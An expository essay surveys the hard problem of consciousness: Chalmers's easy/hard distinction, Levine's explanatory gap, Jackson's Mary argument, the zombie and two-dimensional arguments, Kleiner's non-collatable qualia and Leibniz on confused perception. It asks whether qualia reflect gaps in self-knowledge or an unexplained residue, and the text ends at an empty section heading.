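# The Hard Problem of Consciousness: Are Qualia Gaps in Self-Knowledge or Something Left Unexplained?

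## The question, and the two answers to it

The hard problem of consciousness is the problem of why and how physical processes give rise to experience. Philosophers of mind, neuroscientists, psychologists and computer scientists have worked on it, but they have not found a solution that most of them accept, and they disagree about what sort of problem it is. Some think experience is a real feature of the world that no account of the brain's workings will capture. Others think the workings are all there is, and that people find experience baffling because they can learn so little about those workings through introspection.

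A woman looks at a ripe tomato. Light reaches her retina, cells there respond to its wavelengths in different proportions, and her visual system distinguishes their response from the one a cucumber would produce. She can pick the tomato out of a bowl, remember its colour tomorrow, match it to a paint card and say that it is red. Nobody can fully explain how she does all this, but it is fairly clear that the explanation would describe a mechanism, in neurons or in a program, that takes in light and produces these abilities. The tomato also looks a certain way to her. Would a full account of the mechanism explain why it looks that way, or why it looks like anything at all?

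In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) gave the two parts of this case their now standard names, the easy problems and the hard problem. The easy problems are to explain how a system performs some function, where a function is any causal role in producing behaviour. His list includes telling stimuli apart, integrating information, reporting mental states, directing attention, controlling behaviour and being awake rather than asleep. These problems are easy only relative to the hard one, and he expected the details to take a century or two to work out. The hard problem is to explain why any of this comes with experience.

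Experience, or phenomenal consciousness, is the fact that there is "something it is like" to be in a given state, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. Qualia (singular: quale) are the felt qualities of experiences, such as how red looks or how pain feels. Some writers reserve the word for qualities that could not be physical. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, uses it only for whatever properties characterise what a state is like, and leaves their nature open. His use is better because the narrower definition settles the dispute in advance.

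The computer scientist Drew McDermott uses a machine to draw the same contrast. He writes that he might be able to build a computer that distinguishes red things from green ones, but that at first glance neither colour would look "a certain way" to it. He limits the claim to a first glance because he goes on to defend a computational account of qualia.

### The explanatory gap

Chalmers uses the gene to explain why experience differs from other once-mysterious things that scientists have explained. Someone who accepts that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but complains that nobody has shown how it is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene". But a person can accept that the woman's brain discriminates, categorises and reports red, and still ask why she experiences it, without obviously misunderstanding anything.

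He applies this to a theory of Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who proposed that neural oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz are the basis of consciousness, partly because such oscillations might bind together information that the brain represents separately. If they were right, we would know how the brain represents the tomato's redness and roundness as belonging to one object, but we could still ask why binding them should feel like something. Koch did not claim that the theory answered this question. In a 1992 interview, he proposed forgetting about subjective feelings for the time being and studying visual awareness.

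Joseph Levine had already named this difficulty the explanatory gap in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983). He compares two identity statements, that heat is the motion of molecules and that pain is the firing of C-fibres (a kind of nerve fibre). Physics and chemistry explain how moving molecules could do everything that heat does, such as expanding the mercury in a thermometer, and before the discovery our notion of heat contained nothing beyond that causal role. The firing of C-fibres may likewise explain what pain does, such as making us withdraw a hand and take more care later. But our notion of pain also includes how it feels, and nothing about C-fibres makes them fit that feeling better than another. Similarly, even given a complete physical account of seeing red and of seeing green, it seems just as easy to imagine the two experiences swapped.

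Levine questions his own demand for an explanation. Physicists do not derive the gravitational constant from anything deeper, and few people feel that they have left something out, so he asks why we should not accept the link between C-fibres and pain as a brute fact too. He replies that experience occurs only in highly organised systems, and that materialists expect facts about such systems to follow from facts about their parts. This is a reason to keep looking for an explanation, but it does not prove that one exists, and Levine admits that he has no theory of what makes a phenomenon intelligible.

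Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave an early version of the question in the *Monadology* of 1714. He asks the reader to imagine a machine that can think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a person could walk inside it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to simple substances and not to machines. The argument is weak as he states it, because a visitor inside an adding machine would not see any addition either until someone explained how the gears work together. Chalmers and Levine repair the argument by supposing that the visitor has a complete explanation of how the parts work together, and asking whether the question about experience would remain.

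### Self-knowledge or residue

On the knowledge-gap view, qualia seem irreducible because of what a system does not know, or misrepresents, about itself. A defender might argue that the processes behind the woman's thoughts and words receive the result of her colour vision but not the steps that led to it. When she attends to the redness, she therefore finds something simple that she cannot break into parts. It also seems impossible to convey to someone who has never seen it, which philosophers call ineffability. She finds nothing that resembles a neuron, so she concludes that redness is not neural. That does not follow, just as the lack of a signature does not show that a letter had no author. Her puzzled remarks are also movements of her mouth, which have physical causes if physics has no gaps. A complete science would then explain every word she says, including her protest that science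 has left something out, so the defender asks what an extra quality would contribute.

Defenders of the residue view can accept most of this. They hold that experience is a real feature left over after all structure and function have been explained. They argue that physical accounts describe how things are arranged and how the arrangement changes, and that we can deduce only further arrangements and changes from such descriptions. The look of red does not seem to be either. If it is neither, more self-knowledge of the same kind would not help explain it.

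On this view, science also cannot drop experience the way biologists dropped the vital spirit. People had posited the spirit to explain growth and reproduction, and they had no reason to keep it once chemistry explained those. Chalmers points out that experience is one of the things we set out to explain, not something posited to explain something else. He proposes to treat experience as fundamental, much as physicists came to treat electric charge when mechanical explanations of electromagnetism failed.

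*The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 2018) defines the meta-problem as explaining, in terms that do not mention consciousness, why we think there is a hard problem. This means explaining our problem intuitions, which are dispositions to judge that experience is hard to explain, non-physical, known in a special way or separable from function. Judging and reporting are functions, so the meta-problem is, strictly speaking, one of the easy problems. Both camps have an interest in it, and a dualist (someone who holds that experience is not physical) can work on it alongside a materialist.

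The two sides disagree about what a solution would prove. If the puzzled judgments have a complete explanation that never mentions qualia, defenders of the knowledge-gap view see little reason to keep believing in anything more. Chalmers replies that such an explanation might remove the reason for belief that we get from listening to other people, but not the reason each of us has in our own case. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the woman's grasp of her own experience is evidence about it or one more output of the mechanism. Chalmers concedes that at this point the two sides tend to run out of arguments and fall back on intuition.

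### Four things the slogan can mean

The slogan "qualia are holes in self-knowledge" can mean at least four things, so people who accept it may agree on little. Each meaning needs its own test.

The mildest explanation is that the woman lacks access to the structure of her sensation. Philosophers call this introspective opacity, meaning that introspection does not reveal the mechanisms that produce a mental state. Since this is a claim about the flow of information, the way to test it is to find out which details of colour processing reach the systems behind her reports, and whether redness seems any less simple when more details get through. Opacity can hardly be the whole explanation, though. Chalmers remarks that he may have no idea how his computer implements its processes, yet they do not strike him as non-physical.

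A bolder claim is that her self-model, the representation of her own states and processes, fills the lack with a property of its own. Chalmers describes how this could happen. A system needs to track which of its states are alike but has no access to their physical details, and a simple solution is to mark each state with a primitive quality. To support this claim, someone would have to find the representation, show that it causes the problem intuitions, and explain why our representations of other states, such as beliefs, don't cause equally strong intuitions.

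It also matters whether the self-model simplifies or falsifies. An underground map straightens the lines, but the tunnels exist. If the self-model simplifies in this way, qualia may be real properties of the brain that we grasp coarsely. If it attributes to us a property that nothing has, then illusionism is true, the view that introspection misrepresents us as having phenomenal properties.

Or perhaps the woman has two unconnected concepts of one fact, with no information missing and nothing false. She can think of her state by how it feels, using a phenomenal concept, or in the terms of a neuroscience textbook, but she can't reason from one thought to the other. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) says that a defender of this view must find a feature of phenomenal concepts that human beings really have, that explains why we face the gap, and that itself has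 a physical explanation. He argues that no feature can meet the last two conditions together, because any feature that physics can explain is too weak to produce the gap.

Finally, someone might mean that no system can describe itself completely. An algorithmic self-description (a system's account of its own program, its current internal state, or both) would then always leave something out. Whether such a limit exists is a question for logic and computer science. Even if it does, someone would still have to show that what is left out has anything to do with how red looks. A limit on every machine would not by itself explain why colours and pains puzzle us so much more than digestion does.

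Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. The claims also have different implications for a woman who could inspect her own brain in full detail. If she was puzzled because she lacked access, her puzzlement should shrink, but if she was puzzled because two of her concepts were unconnected, she could follow every neuron and remain just as puzzled. All four claims are compatible with an unexplained residue, because a creature could have both real, irreducible qualia and poor introspection.

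### Gaps in knowledge and gaps in nature

This is why philosophers distinguish an epistemic gap, a gap in what we can know or derive, from an ontological gap, a gap in what exists. Let P be the complete physical truth about the universe and Q be some truth about experience, such as that the woman is experiencing red. There is an epistemic gap if nobody, however good at reasoning, could work out Q from P alone, which means that "if P, then Q" is not knowable a priori. There is an ontological gap if P could have been true without Q being true.

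The thought experiments about Mary and zombies are meant to establish the epistemic gap first, and then the ontological gap on the basis of it. Mary is a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has never seen red. Zombies are physical duplicates of us without experience. The step from the epistemic gap to the ontological gap needs its own argument, because two concepts can refer to the same thing. People had a concept of water long before they had a concept of H2O, even though water is H2O.

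Chalmers sorts the main positions by which of these gaps they involve, and labels them with letters.

| Position | Epistemic gap? | Ontological gap? | What its defenders hold about the look of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | No, or only an apparent one | No | Once we have explained the functions, nothing remains to explain |
| Type B | Yes, permanently | No | It is a physical or functional state, though we cannot deduce this from physics |
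| Type C | Yes, but closable in principle | No | A better theory, or a better mind, would see how it follows from the physical facts |
| Types D, E and F | Yes | Yes | It is a fundamental feature of the world, or depends on one that physics does not describe |

Chalmers thinks type C is unstable and turns into one of the neighbouring views once its defenders say how the gap would close. The knowledge-gap view can take either of the other materialist forms. A type-A materialist uses facts about self-knowledge to explain why we wrongly believe in an epistemic gap, while a type-B materialist uses them to explain why the gap exists. Opacity and a self-model that misrepresents the mind suit type A best, whereas the idea of two concepts for one fact was developed to defend type B.

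Type B is probably more popular than the debate between the extremes suggests. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 62.4 per cent said that the hard problem is genuine and 29.7 per cent said that it is not. In an earlier round, which Chalmers cites, 56 per cent endorsed physicalism about the mind and 27 per cent endorsed non-physicalism. The two rounds did not poll the same group, but their results are hard to reconcile unless many philosophers accept that there is a hard problem and remain physicalists.

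Levine's 1983 paper takes the middle position. He argues that we may be unable to tell which identity between mental and physical states is true, but says outright that this does not show materialism to be false. Suppose we met aliens who behaved as if in pain, but whose hydraulic nervous systems opened "D-valves" where ours fire C-fibres. Levine sees no evidence that could decide whether pain is the firing of C-fibres alone or either of the two. His confidence in the middle position seems to have weakened since. According to Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, his later work moves towards strong emergentism, roughly the view that organised matter can have new properties that the facts about its parts do not explain.

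David Papineau (2011), by contrast, remains a materialist. He attributes the impression of a gap entirely to an intuitive conviction that dualism is true, which can persist despite contrary evidence. Materialists of his kind often add that identities need no explanation. If pain just is a certain brain state, it makes no sense to ask why the one accompanies the other. Chalmers replies that familiar identities can be deduced from the physical facts. Someone who knew all those facts could deduce that water is H2O, because they settle which substance fills the lakes and behaves as water does. He argues that nobody could deduce what red looks like in the same way, so the type-B materialist has to accept a basic link between brain and experience that works like a law of nature, and call it an identity.

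## Arguments that a full functional description leaves experience out

Chalmers claims that nobody could deduce the look of red from the physical facts. This claim needs an argument, because people once could not deduce the facts of heredity from chemistry either. Philosophers have offered several arguments, which differ in how much they would prove. Levine's would show only that we cannot understand why a physical state feels as it does, whereas Frank Jackson and Chalmers want to show that materialism is false. *Reductive explanation and the 'explanatory gap'* likewise places Jackson and Chalmers among the writers who infer some form of dualism from the gap, and Levine, Colin McGinn and Scott Sturgeon among those who think dualism does not follow.

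### Structure and dynamics

The most general argument concerns the form that physical explanations take. MIT's *David Chalmers, ‘The hard problem of consciousness’* (2016) reprints parts of a textbook essay in which Chalmers gives it in a few lines. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. A physical account describes only structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged and how the arrangement changes.
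2. From a description of structure and dynamics we can deduce only more structure and dynamics.
3. The fact that a process comes with experience is not a fact about structure or dynamics.
4. Therefore no physical account, however complete, lets us deduce that a process comes with experience.

Learning shows why the second premise is plausible. An animal has learned something when its capacities for behaviour have changed in response to information about its surroundings. This already describes structure and dynamics, though on a larger scale than atoms, so a neuroscientist who finds the mechanism behind the change has explained learning. Chalmers thinks the same is true of life, since an account of life only has to explain how organisms reproduce, adapt, metabolise and so on. A complete wiring diagram of the woman's visual system would likewise let us work out which fruit she will pick from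 the bowl and what she will say about it. Chalmers allows that experience may also have a function, but he denies that explaining the function would automatically explain the experience.

A type-A materialist will reject the premise that experience is something other than structure and dynamics, and has a case for doing so, because much of what a person knows about red is relational. Red looks more like orange than like green, and paler and deeper reds form a series. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers himself accepts that we can easily discuss such relations between experiences, and says the difficulty lies in the qualities that are related. But the argument assumes, without showing, that something of the look of red remains once all its relations are in place. The thought experiments about Mary and zombies are meant to make that assumption hard to reject.

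Even if every premise is true, the argument's conclusion is only about explanation. Russellian monists believe that matter has a nature physics does not describe, and that experience depends on that nature. If they are right, the argument shows that physics gives an incomplete description of the brain, not that experience is something apart from the brain. Chalmers also concludes that consciousness is not reducible to physical processes, but for that he needs a principle that connects what we can deduce with what exists.

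### The feeling of pain

Levine adapted his argument from one by the philosopher Saul Kripke, who did draw a conclusion about what exists. Kripke holds that if heat is the motion of molecules, it could not have been anything else, because both expressions pick out the same thing in every possible situation. When we seem to imagine heat without moving molecules, he says, we are really imagining some other phenomenon that causes the same sensations and raises the mercury in thermometers. He argues that this explanation doesn't work for pain. If we imagine a creature that feels pain but has no C-fibres, we can't say that its state merely feels like pain, because whatever feels like pain is pain. Kripke therefore sees no way to explain away the impression that pain could exist without C-fibres, and he concludes that pain is not the firing of C-fibres.

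Levine does not accept that conclusion. A materialist can insist that the identity holds and that our impression to the contrary reflects only the state of our knowledge. Levine asks instead why the impression is so stubborn with pain when it gives way so easily with heat. His answer amounts to this argument:

1. Our concept of pain includes how pain feels as well as what it does.
2. Facts about C-fibres explain what pain does, but they do not make it intelligible that pain feels as it does.
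3. An identity leaves an explanatory gap if it leaves part of our concept of the thing unexplained.
4. Therefore "pain is the firing of C-fibres" leaves an explanatory gap, even if it is true.

"Heat is the motion of molecules" and "water is H2O" leave no such explanatory gap. The motion of molecules may not explain why heat feels warm, but Levine counts this as the same problem about experience, because the feeling of warmth is a state of the person who touches the stove.

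Most materialists of Levine's day did not identify pain with nerve fibres. They were functionalists, who identify it with a functional state, roughly a state of the brain's program, which many different materials could run. Levine thinks this leaves the same gap. He borrows an example from Ned Block, in which the entire nation of China satisfies the functional description of pain, with the citizens playing the parts of the program. It seems possible that the nation would not be in pain. It also seems possible that two people could share a functional description even though an apple looks to one the way a cucumber looks to the other. Some functionalists responded that the program determines whether a creature has experiences at all, while the material that runs it determines what they are like. But this again identifies a feeling with a physical state, so the same gap remains.

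Levine uses the explanatory gap to explain why we can imagine pain without C-fibre firing, or the reverse. John Locke had written that God attached our ideas to the movements of particles and could have attached them differently. Levine comments that as long as the connection between two things seems arbitrary, we will be able to imagine one without the other. If he is right, we can imagine zombies because we don't understand the link between brain and experience. That helps materialists somewhat, because failing to understand a link is a poor reason to think it could have been absent.

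An explanation of why C-fibres feel as they do would also tell us which of their properties another creature must share to feel the same. Levine thinks we cannot find this out without such an explanation. He thinks a materialist can escape this problem only by denying or dissolving the intuition that pain has a feel beyond its function, and he notes that many materialists would be reluctant to reject qualia to this extent.

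Levine's argument is harder to reject than Kripke's because it concludes much less. Someone who rejects it has to hold either that the feel of pain is nothing more than its causal role, or that a better description of the brain will one day explain why pain feels the way it does. Levine does not prove that such an explanation is impossible.

### What Mary learns

Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, looked for an argument that would persuade people who do not already believe in qualia. The idea was older, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* cites C. D. Broad (1925) as an arguable forerunner. Jackson begins with a man called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups. If someone shuffles the tomatoes while Fred is blindfolded, he later sorts them into exactly the same groups. Fred explains that he sees two colours where the rest of us see one, and that they look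 as different to him as yellow and blue do. Physiologists confirm that his eyes and brain distinguish two bands of wavelengths that ours do not.

Even if we learned everything physical about Fred, it seems we still would not know what his extra colour looks like. Jackson adds that if surgeons could transplant Fred's optical system into someone else, people would be excited to find out. They would have little reason to be excited if they already knew from the physical facts.

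Mary makes the same point with ordinary colours. She studies the neurophysiology of vision from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television. She learns which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, and how this eventually leads a person's vocal cords to produce the sentence "The sky is blue". Then she leaves the room and sees something red. In a reply to the philosopher Paul Churchland, Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, gives the argument in its most careful form:

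1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. When she gets out she learns something new about other people, so her earlier knowledge of them was incomplete.
3. Therefore there are truths about other people that the physical story omits.

"Physical" here includes everything in a completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, along with all the causal and functional facts that follow from them. So if the argument works, it applies to a complete functional description as much as to a list of particles.

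The premises are about other people because a physicalist (here the same as a materialist) can accept that Mary learns facts about her own experience of red once she has one. Before her release she had no such experience, so there were no facts about it for her to know. But other people had been seeing tomatoes all along. On her release she realises that their experiences had a feature that was obvious to them and hidden from her, although she knew all the physical facts about them.

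Churchland objected that the argument confuses two kinds of knowledge, knowing a thing by description and knowing it by acquaintance. Jackson replied that the kind does not matter, only whether Mary knows everything there is to know while she is in the room. Churchland also objected that the argument would refute dualism as well, since a dualist could lecture Mary on qualia over the same television and she would still learn something from seeing a tomato. Jackson replied that such lectures would not contain everything about qualia, whereas black-and-white lectures could contain all of physics and functionalist psychology. His argument depends on this last claim, because if the look of red is a physical feature of the brain that nobody can fully convey in a lecture, then Mary did not know everything physical.

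Another reply is to deny that Mary learns anything. Daniel Dennett has defended this position using RoboMary, a robot version of Mary. Jackson finds it very hard to believe that Mary could have closed the gap by drawing more logical consequences from what she knew. He allows that she might have been able to imagine red, but argues that if physicalism were true she would not have needed to, because she would already have known what seeing red is like.

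#### The ability reply

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow accept that something important happens to Mary, but deny that she learns a fact. On their view, she gains the ability to imagine and remember red, which is knowledge how rather than knowledge that. Similarly, a person may know every fact about swimming and still be unable to swim, but this doesn't mean that any facts were missing.

Jackson agrees that Mary gains abilities but argues that she gains something else too. He imagines that she heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds while still in the room. When she first sees a tomato, she thinks she now knows what other people's experiences are like. Then she remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising wildly from a single case. In the end she decides that she does know. Jackson concludes that she must have been wavering about whether she had learned a fact about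 other people, because her abilities stayed the same throughout.

The example is ingenious but does not settle the matter. Mary may be wondering whether the state she can now imagine is the one other people are in when they look at tomatoes. That is a factual question, but a physicalist can say that she already answered it in the room, in the language of neuroscience, and is now asking it in a new way. This response goes beyond the ability reply, towards the view that Mary has acquired a phenomenal concept of a fact she already knew. Jackson claims only to have a valid argument with highly plausible premises, rather than a proof, and says that philosophers can expect little more in this area.

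#### Jackson changes his mind

In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson rejects his own argument, which he had earlier combined with epiphenomenalism, the view that qualia have no effects on the physical world. But physical events cause Mary to go from not knowing what red is like to knowing. Seeing red affects her brain and leaves a memory trace, which sustains her knowledge after she looks away. Jackson adds a rough maxim that we should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causal origins requires. Since the best theory of how Mary got her new opinion includes only physical causes, he concludes that she should not think she has learned anything beyond the physical facts.

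In 1982 Jackson thought we could know about qualia even if they had no effect on the brain. A report in one newspaper can be good evidence that another paper carries a similar report, even though neither report caused the other, so he suggested that a brain state might be evidence of a quale that had no effect on it. In his later postscript he rejects the comparison. One report is evidence of the other only because we know that the same event led to both, and that knowledge depends on how newspaper reports in general affect us.

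Jackson still has to explain why it seems so obvious that Mary learns something non-physical. He points out that we have to put many facts together to learn that a drug slows a disease, or that the weather in Chicago is typical for the season, whereas we can see that an object is round just by looking. He now thinks that sensory experience represents complicated relational and functional facts about what is happening inside us, but that we get this information as quickly and easily as we see that an object is round. The information therefore seems to be about an intrinsic quality, one that a thing has in itself and not through its relations. No intrinsic physical quality fits, so we take it to be non-physical.

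This knowledge-gap explanation comes from Jackson, the philosopher who gave the residue view its best-known example. It is promising because it accounts for both what the representation leaves out (the gathering of relational facts) and why the result would seem simple. But Jackson only says that the look of red can in principle be deduced in our world. He does not carry out the deduction, and his maxim does not show how anyone could. The maxim also assumes that our right to believe in our own experience depends entirely on what causes the belief. Chalmers need not accept the maxim, because he thinks each of us has a reason to believe in experience that does not come from an inference about the belief's causes.

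### From conceiving of zombies to refuting materialism

Jackson's 1982 paper also discusses zombies, as part of what he calls the modal argument. He does not rely on this argument because it depends on an intuition that some people sincerely lack, and he notes that Robert Kirk once had the intuition but came to doubt it. He also points out that zombies might be impossible even if qualia are not reducible to anything physical. Some philosophers think that two worlds alike in every natural respect must be alike in beauty, though beauty does not reduce to natural facts, and qualia might depend on physics in a similar way. So someone could accept that Mary learns a new fact while denying that zombies are possible.

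Chalmers's *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* gives the simple form of the zombie argument. P is again the complete physical truth, Q is the truth that someone is conscious, and ~ means "not", so P & ~Q describes a zombie world.

1. P & ~Q is conceivable.
2. If P & ~Q is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If P & ~Q is metaphysically possible, materialism is false.
4. Therefore materialism is false.

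Something is metaphysically possible if it could have been the case in the broadest sense, even under different laws of nature. Nobody in this debate thinks zombies exist. The argument needs only one possible person whose experience differs slightly from that of an exact physical duplicate, not a whole world of zombies.

The step from the possibility of zombies to the falsity of materialism is the least controversial. In Kripke's image, if a zombie world is possible, then God still had to add experience after fixing the physical facts. The argument needs a small repair, because materialists can allow that some other world has all our physics plus some ghostly extra experience. If Q were a negative truth, such as the truth that nobody has a certain experience, it could be false in such a world without threatening materialism. Chalmers therefore restricts Q to positive truths, or else adds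 to P the statement that the world contains nothing beyond what P requires.

#### What we can conceive

People often conceive of impossible things. For example, we may be unable to rule out that a long mathematical statement is false, even if it has been proved. Chalmers calls this prima facie conceivability and agrees that it proves little. His argument depends on ideal conceivability, which a statement has if perfect reasoning could not rule it out without help from observation. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and its negation may both seem conceivable to us, but there is no reason to think that both would remain conceivable under ideal reasoning.

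Chalmers also distinguishes between being unable to rule something out and being able to imagine in detail a coherent situation in which it is true. The argument has a version for each, and he thinks the difference rarely matters.

A defender of the knowledge-gap view can object that if we know little about how our own minds work, zombies might seem conceivable to us even if they are not ideally conceivable, just as the falsity of a theorem can seem conceivable before it is proved. Chalmers therefore needs some reason to think that more knowledge would not expose a contradiction. His best candidate is the structure-and-dynamics argument, which would show that further physical detail could not reveal one. The zombie argument then depends on the same doubtful premise, that experience is something other than structure and dynamics.

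#### The two-dimensional step

The second difficulty is that zombies may be conceivable yet impossible, as "water is not H2O" seems to be. That statement is conceivable even on ideal reflection, because reasoning alone cannot tell us what water is made of. But water is H2O and, if Kripke is right, could not have been anything else.

Chalmers answers by asking what we conceive of when we conceive that water is not H2O. We might imagine Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the lakes and oceans is another substance, XYZ. Such a place is possible, and we can describe it in two ways, which give the framework its two dimensions. We can treat Twin Earth as a hypothesis about our own world. If we discovered that our lakes contained XYZ, we should say that water is not H2O. Or we can hold fixed that our water is H2O and treat Twin Earth as a way things might have been, in which case we should say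 that it has no water, only a liquid that resembles it.

| Is "water is not H2O" true? | If our own world turned out like this | As a way things might have been, given that our water is H2O |
|---|---|---|
| World with H2O in the lakes | No | No |
| World with XYZ in the lakes | Yes | No |

The sentence's primary intension is the pattern of answers in the first column, and its secondary intension is the pattern in the second. A sentence is 1-possible if the answer is "yes" for some world in the first column, and 2-possible if the answer is "yes" for some world in the second. "Water is not H2O" is 1-possible but not 2-possible. Chalmers argues that the other standard examples work the same way. For example, "heat is not the motion of molecules" is 1-possible because there is a world where something other than moving molecules causes our sensations of heat. None of these examples counts against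 the principle that whatever is ideally conceivable is 1-possible.

Materialism, however, requires that P could not have been true without Q, which means that P & ~Q must not be 2-possible. So the argument needs another step:

1. P & ~Q is conceivable.
2. If P & ~Q is conceivable, it is 1-possible.
3. If P & ~Q is 1-possible, it is 2-possible.
4. If P & ~Q is 2-possible, materialism is false.
5. Therefore materialism is false.

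The new step holds if the two intensions coincide for both P and Q. Chalmers, following Kripke, finds this plausible for Q because, although XYZ can look like water without being water, it is hard to see how something could feel like consciousness without being consciousness. Schroer argues against the claim that the two intensions of phenomenal concepts coincide in all worlds.

P is more troublesome because "mass" might work as "water" does, referring to whatever plays a certain role in our world. The world we conceive of might then contain pseudo-mass, which plays the role of mass without being mass, and that world's lack of consciousness would not show whether real mass brings consciousness with it. Russellian monists can therefore accept that zombies are conceivable and still deny that a true duplicate of our world, with real mass in it, could lack experience.

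#### Does conceivability show possibility?

A type-B materialist grants that P & ~Q is ideally conceivable but denies that it is possible in either sense. On this view, no possible world matches what we imagine when we imagine pain apart from the brain state it is identical to. The examples of water and heat alone don't refute this position, but Chalmers can point out that in those cases we conceive of a real possibility and merely misdescribe it. A materialist who rejects the link between conceivability and possibility therefore has to say that consciousness is an exception.

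That puts some pressure on the materialist, but perhaps less than Chalmers would like. The familiar examples give his principle only inductive support, and they all concern things we know through their effects on us. Both sides agree that we come to know our own experience in an unusual way, so it would not be very surprising if a principle that holds for lakes and thermometers failed for experience.

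The two-dimensional argument against physicalism still draws criticism. Mendonça and Telles de Menezes (2023), in *A Scrutiny of the Two-Dimensional Argument Against Physicalism*, call it arguably the most ingenious attempt to base a view of fundamental reality on considerations about knowledge. If it is sound, it shows that consciousness is something additional to the physical, or at least that physics does not describe everything consciousness depends on. Neither Levine's argument nor the argument from structure and dynamics would establish this without further argument.

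### A gap that depends on comparison

Levine's argument and Chalmers's both depend on what counts as an explanation. Levine noticed that the explanatory gap might disappear under the deductive-nomological model, a standard account on which we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the circumstances. We could use "Pain is the firing of C-fibres" as a premise to deduce, for instance, that a particular patient is in pain. Levine therefore set the model aside as insufficient for his purposes.

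Johannes Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, argues that there is a gap on this model too, and on the other main ones, but he locates it elsewhere. He thinks that Chalmers's notion of explanation is too narrow, and starts instead from what researchers can compare. He calls an aspect of experience non-collatable if there is no reasonable method for establishing that different people in an experiment have the same one. Two people who look at a clear sky can check that they use the word "blue", that the same wavelengths reach their eyes and even that similar groups of neurons are active. Kleiner holds that none of this tells them whether the sky looks the same to both. He then defines qualia as the non-collatable aspects of experience, so that a felt quality would no longer count as a quale if people could compare it. His argument is short:

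1. All the standard models of scientific explanation presuppose that researchers can identify what they are explaining from one person to another.
2. Nobody can identify qualia, in Kleiner's sense, from one person to another.
3. Therefore no standard scientific explanation can tell us why a person has one quale and not another.

Kleiner uses mathematics to measure how much of experience ordinary science leaves out. Each person labels his or her experiences, and the set of labels, together with the relations between experiences that people can compare, forms an experience space E. The relabellings that leave all these relations unchanged are the automorphisms of E, and they form a group, Aut(E). If an automorphism turns the label e into the label f, no comparison people can make will distinguish an experience of e from an experience of f. Kleiner writes [e] for the set of all labels that automorphisms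 can turn e into. Scientists can study this set by ordinary methods but cannot determine which of its members a given person experiences.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that people saw only shades of grey and could compare only how different two shades look. The shades lie on a line from 0 for black to 1 for white. If we swap every shade x with 1 − x, all the differences stay the same, so nobody could find out whether your black looks like my white. The set [black] therefore contains both black and white. But the swap leaves the grey exactly in the middle unchanged, so everyone who shares this space can refer to it without ambiguity.

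For real colours, Kleiner uses the spaces that colour scientists have built. Colours are points in three dimensions, and the structure of the space represents which changes look continuous, what mixtures look like and how different two colours appear. The relevant relabellings are those that preserve all the distances. Their number depends on the exact shape of the space, which researchers can measure, so the size of Kleiner's gap is partly an empirical matter. A lopsided colour space would allow fewer undetectable differences between people than a symmetrical one.

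Some philosophers expect that neuroscience will eventually let us compare experiences. Kleiner replies that researchers could not infer or test a theory about a particular quale unless they could already compare it. He proposes writing theories that link individual labels to physical states, and requiring that the laws keep their form when the labels are permuted. He compares this to general relativity, whose laws do not depend on a choice of coordinates.

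Kleiner's result does not favour the residue view over the knowledge-gap view. He says that it makes no difference whether qualia are fundamental or result from the way a system is built. A defender of the knowledge-gap view could accept every step and add that our brains label their own states in ways we cannot compare with other people's. The gap he identifies is also narrower than the hard problem. Even if the space of colours had no symmetries, so that each person's red had a unique place in it, we could still ask why seeing red feels like anything.

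## How a system loses information about its own sensations

Kleiner's gap appears when two people try to compare their experiences. On the knowledge-gap view, each person already has a gap within them, because the processes behind their thoughts and words receive only the result of colour vision. The view's account of qualia begins with this loss of information.

### Colours whose parts we do not notice

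Leibniz described such a loss in *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684), thirty years before he wrote about the mill. He calls our knowledge of a thing clear if we can recognise the thing, and distinct if we can also list the marks we recognise it by. An assayer has distinct knowledge of gold because he can list the tests that separate it from similar metals. Our knowledge of colours, smells and tastes is clear but confused, meaning that we have no such list. We can tell red from green at once but can't say how, so we can't explain red to a blind man. Similarly, painters may see that a picture is bad but be able to say only that it lacks a certain *je ne sais quoi*.

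Leibniz thinks that when we perceive a colour, we really perceive only shapes and motions too small and too numerous for us to attend to one by one, so he does not infer that red is simple. He compares perceiving a colour to looking at a fine mixture of yellow and blue powder. We sense only yellow and blue, he says, but we don't notice this, and we invent green for ourselves.

Leibniz's comparison is of limited help because it explains one colour in terms of two others. With a magnifying glass we could see yellow and blue grains in the green powder, but it is much harder to imagine looking closely at yellow and finding shapes and motions. Leibniz also argues that our notions of colours must be composite because colours have causes, but a complicated cause can have a simple effect. An intricate lock, for example, either opens or stays shut. He needs a reason to think that the perception keeps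 the complexity of its cause. Modern versions of his idea avoid this problem by supposing that most of that complexity is lost.

*Was Leibniz Confused about Confusion?* (Puryear, 2005) points out a consequence of Leibniz's view of colour. Leibniz held that colours are physical properties of bodies, and he repeatedly said that white is nothing but a collection of small convex mirrors. If so, a man born blind should be able to acquire ideas of colours by studying physics. That seems to conflict with Leibniz's remark that we can't explain red to a blind man, unless knowing what red is differs from being able to recognise it by sight. A blind physicist could then list the properties that define red, as an assayer can for gold, while most sighted people could only recognise it, as a painter recognises a bad picture without being able to say what is wrong with it. Before she sees colour, Jackson's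 Mary has the physicist's kind of knowledge too, and Leibniz's distinction does not settle whether she lacks a fact or only a way of recognising one.

Leibniz believed that information is lost, but he did not think this solved the problem of perception. He took colours to be confused perceptions of tiny motions, yet he denied that any machine could perceive.

### Symbols that a program can only tell apart

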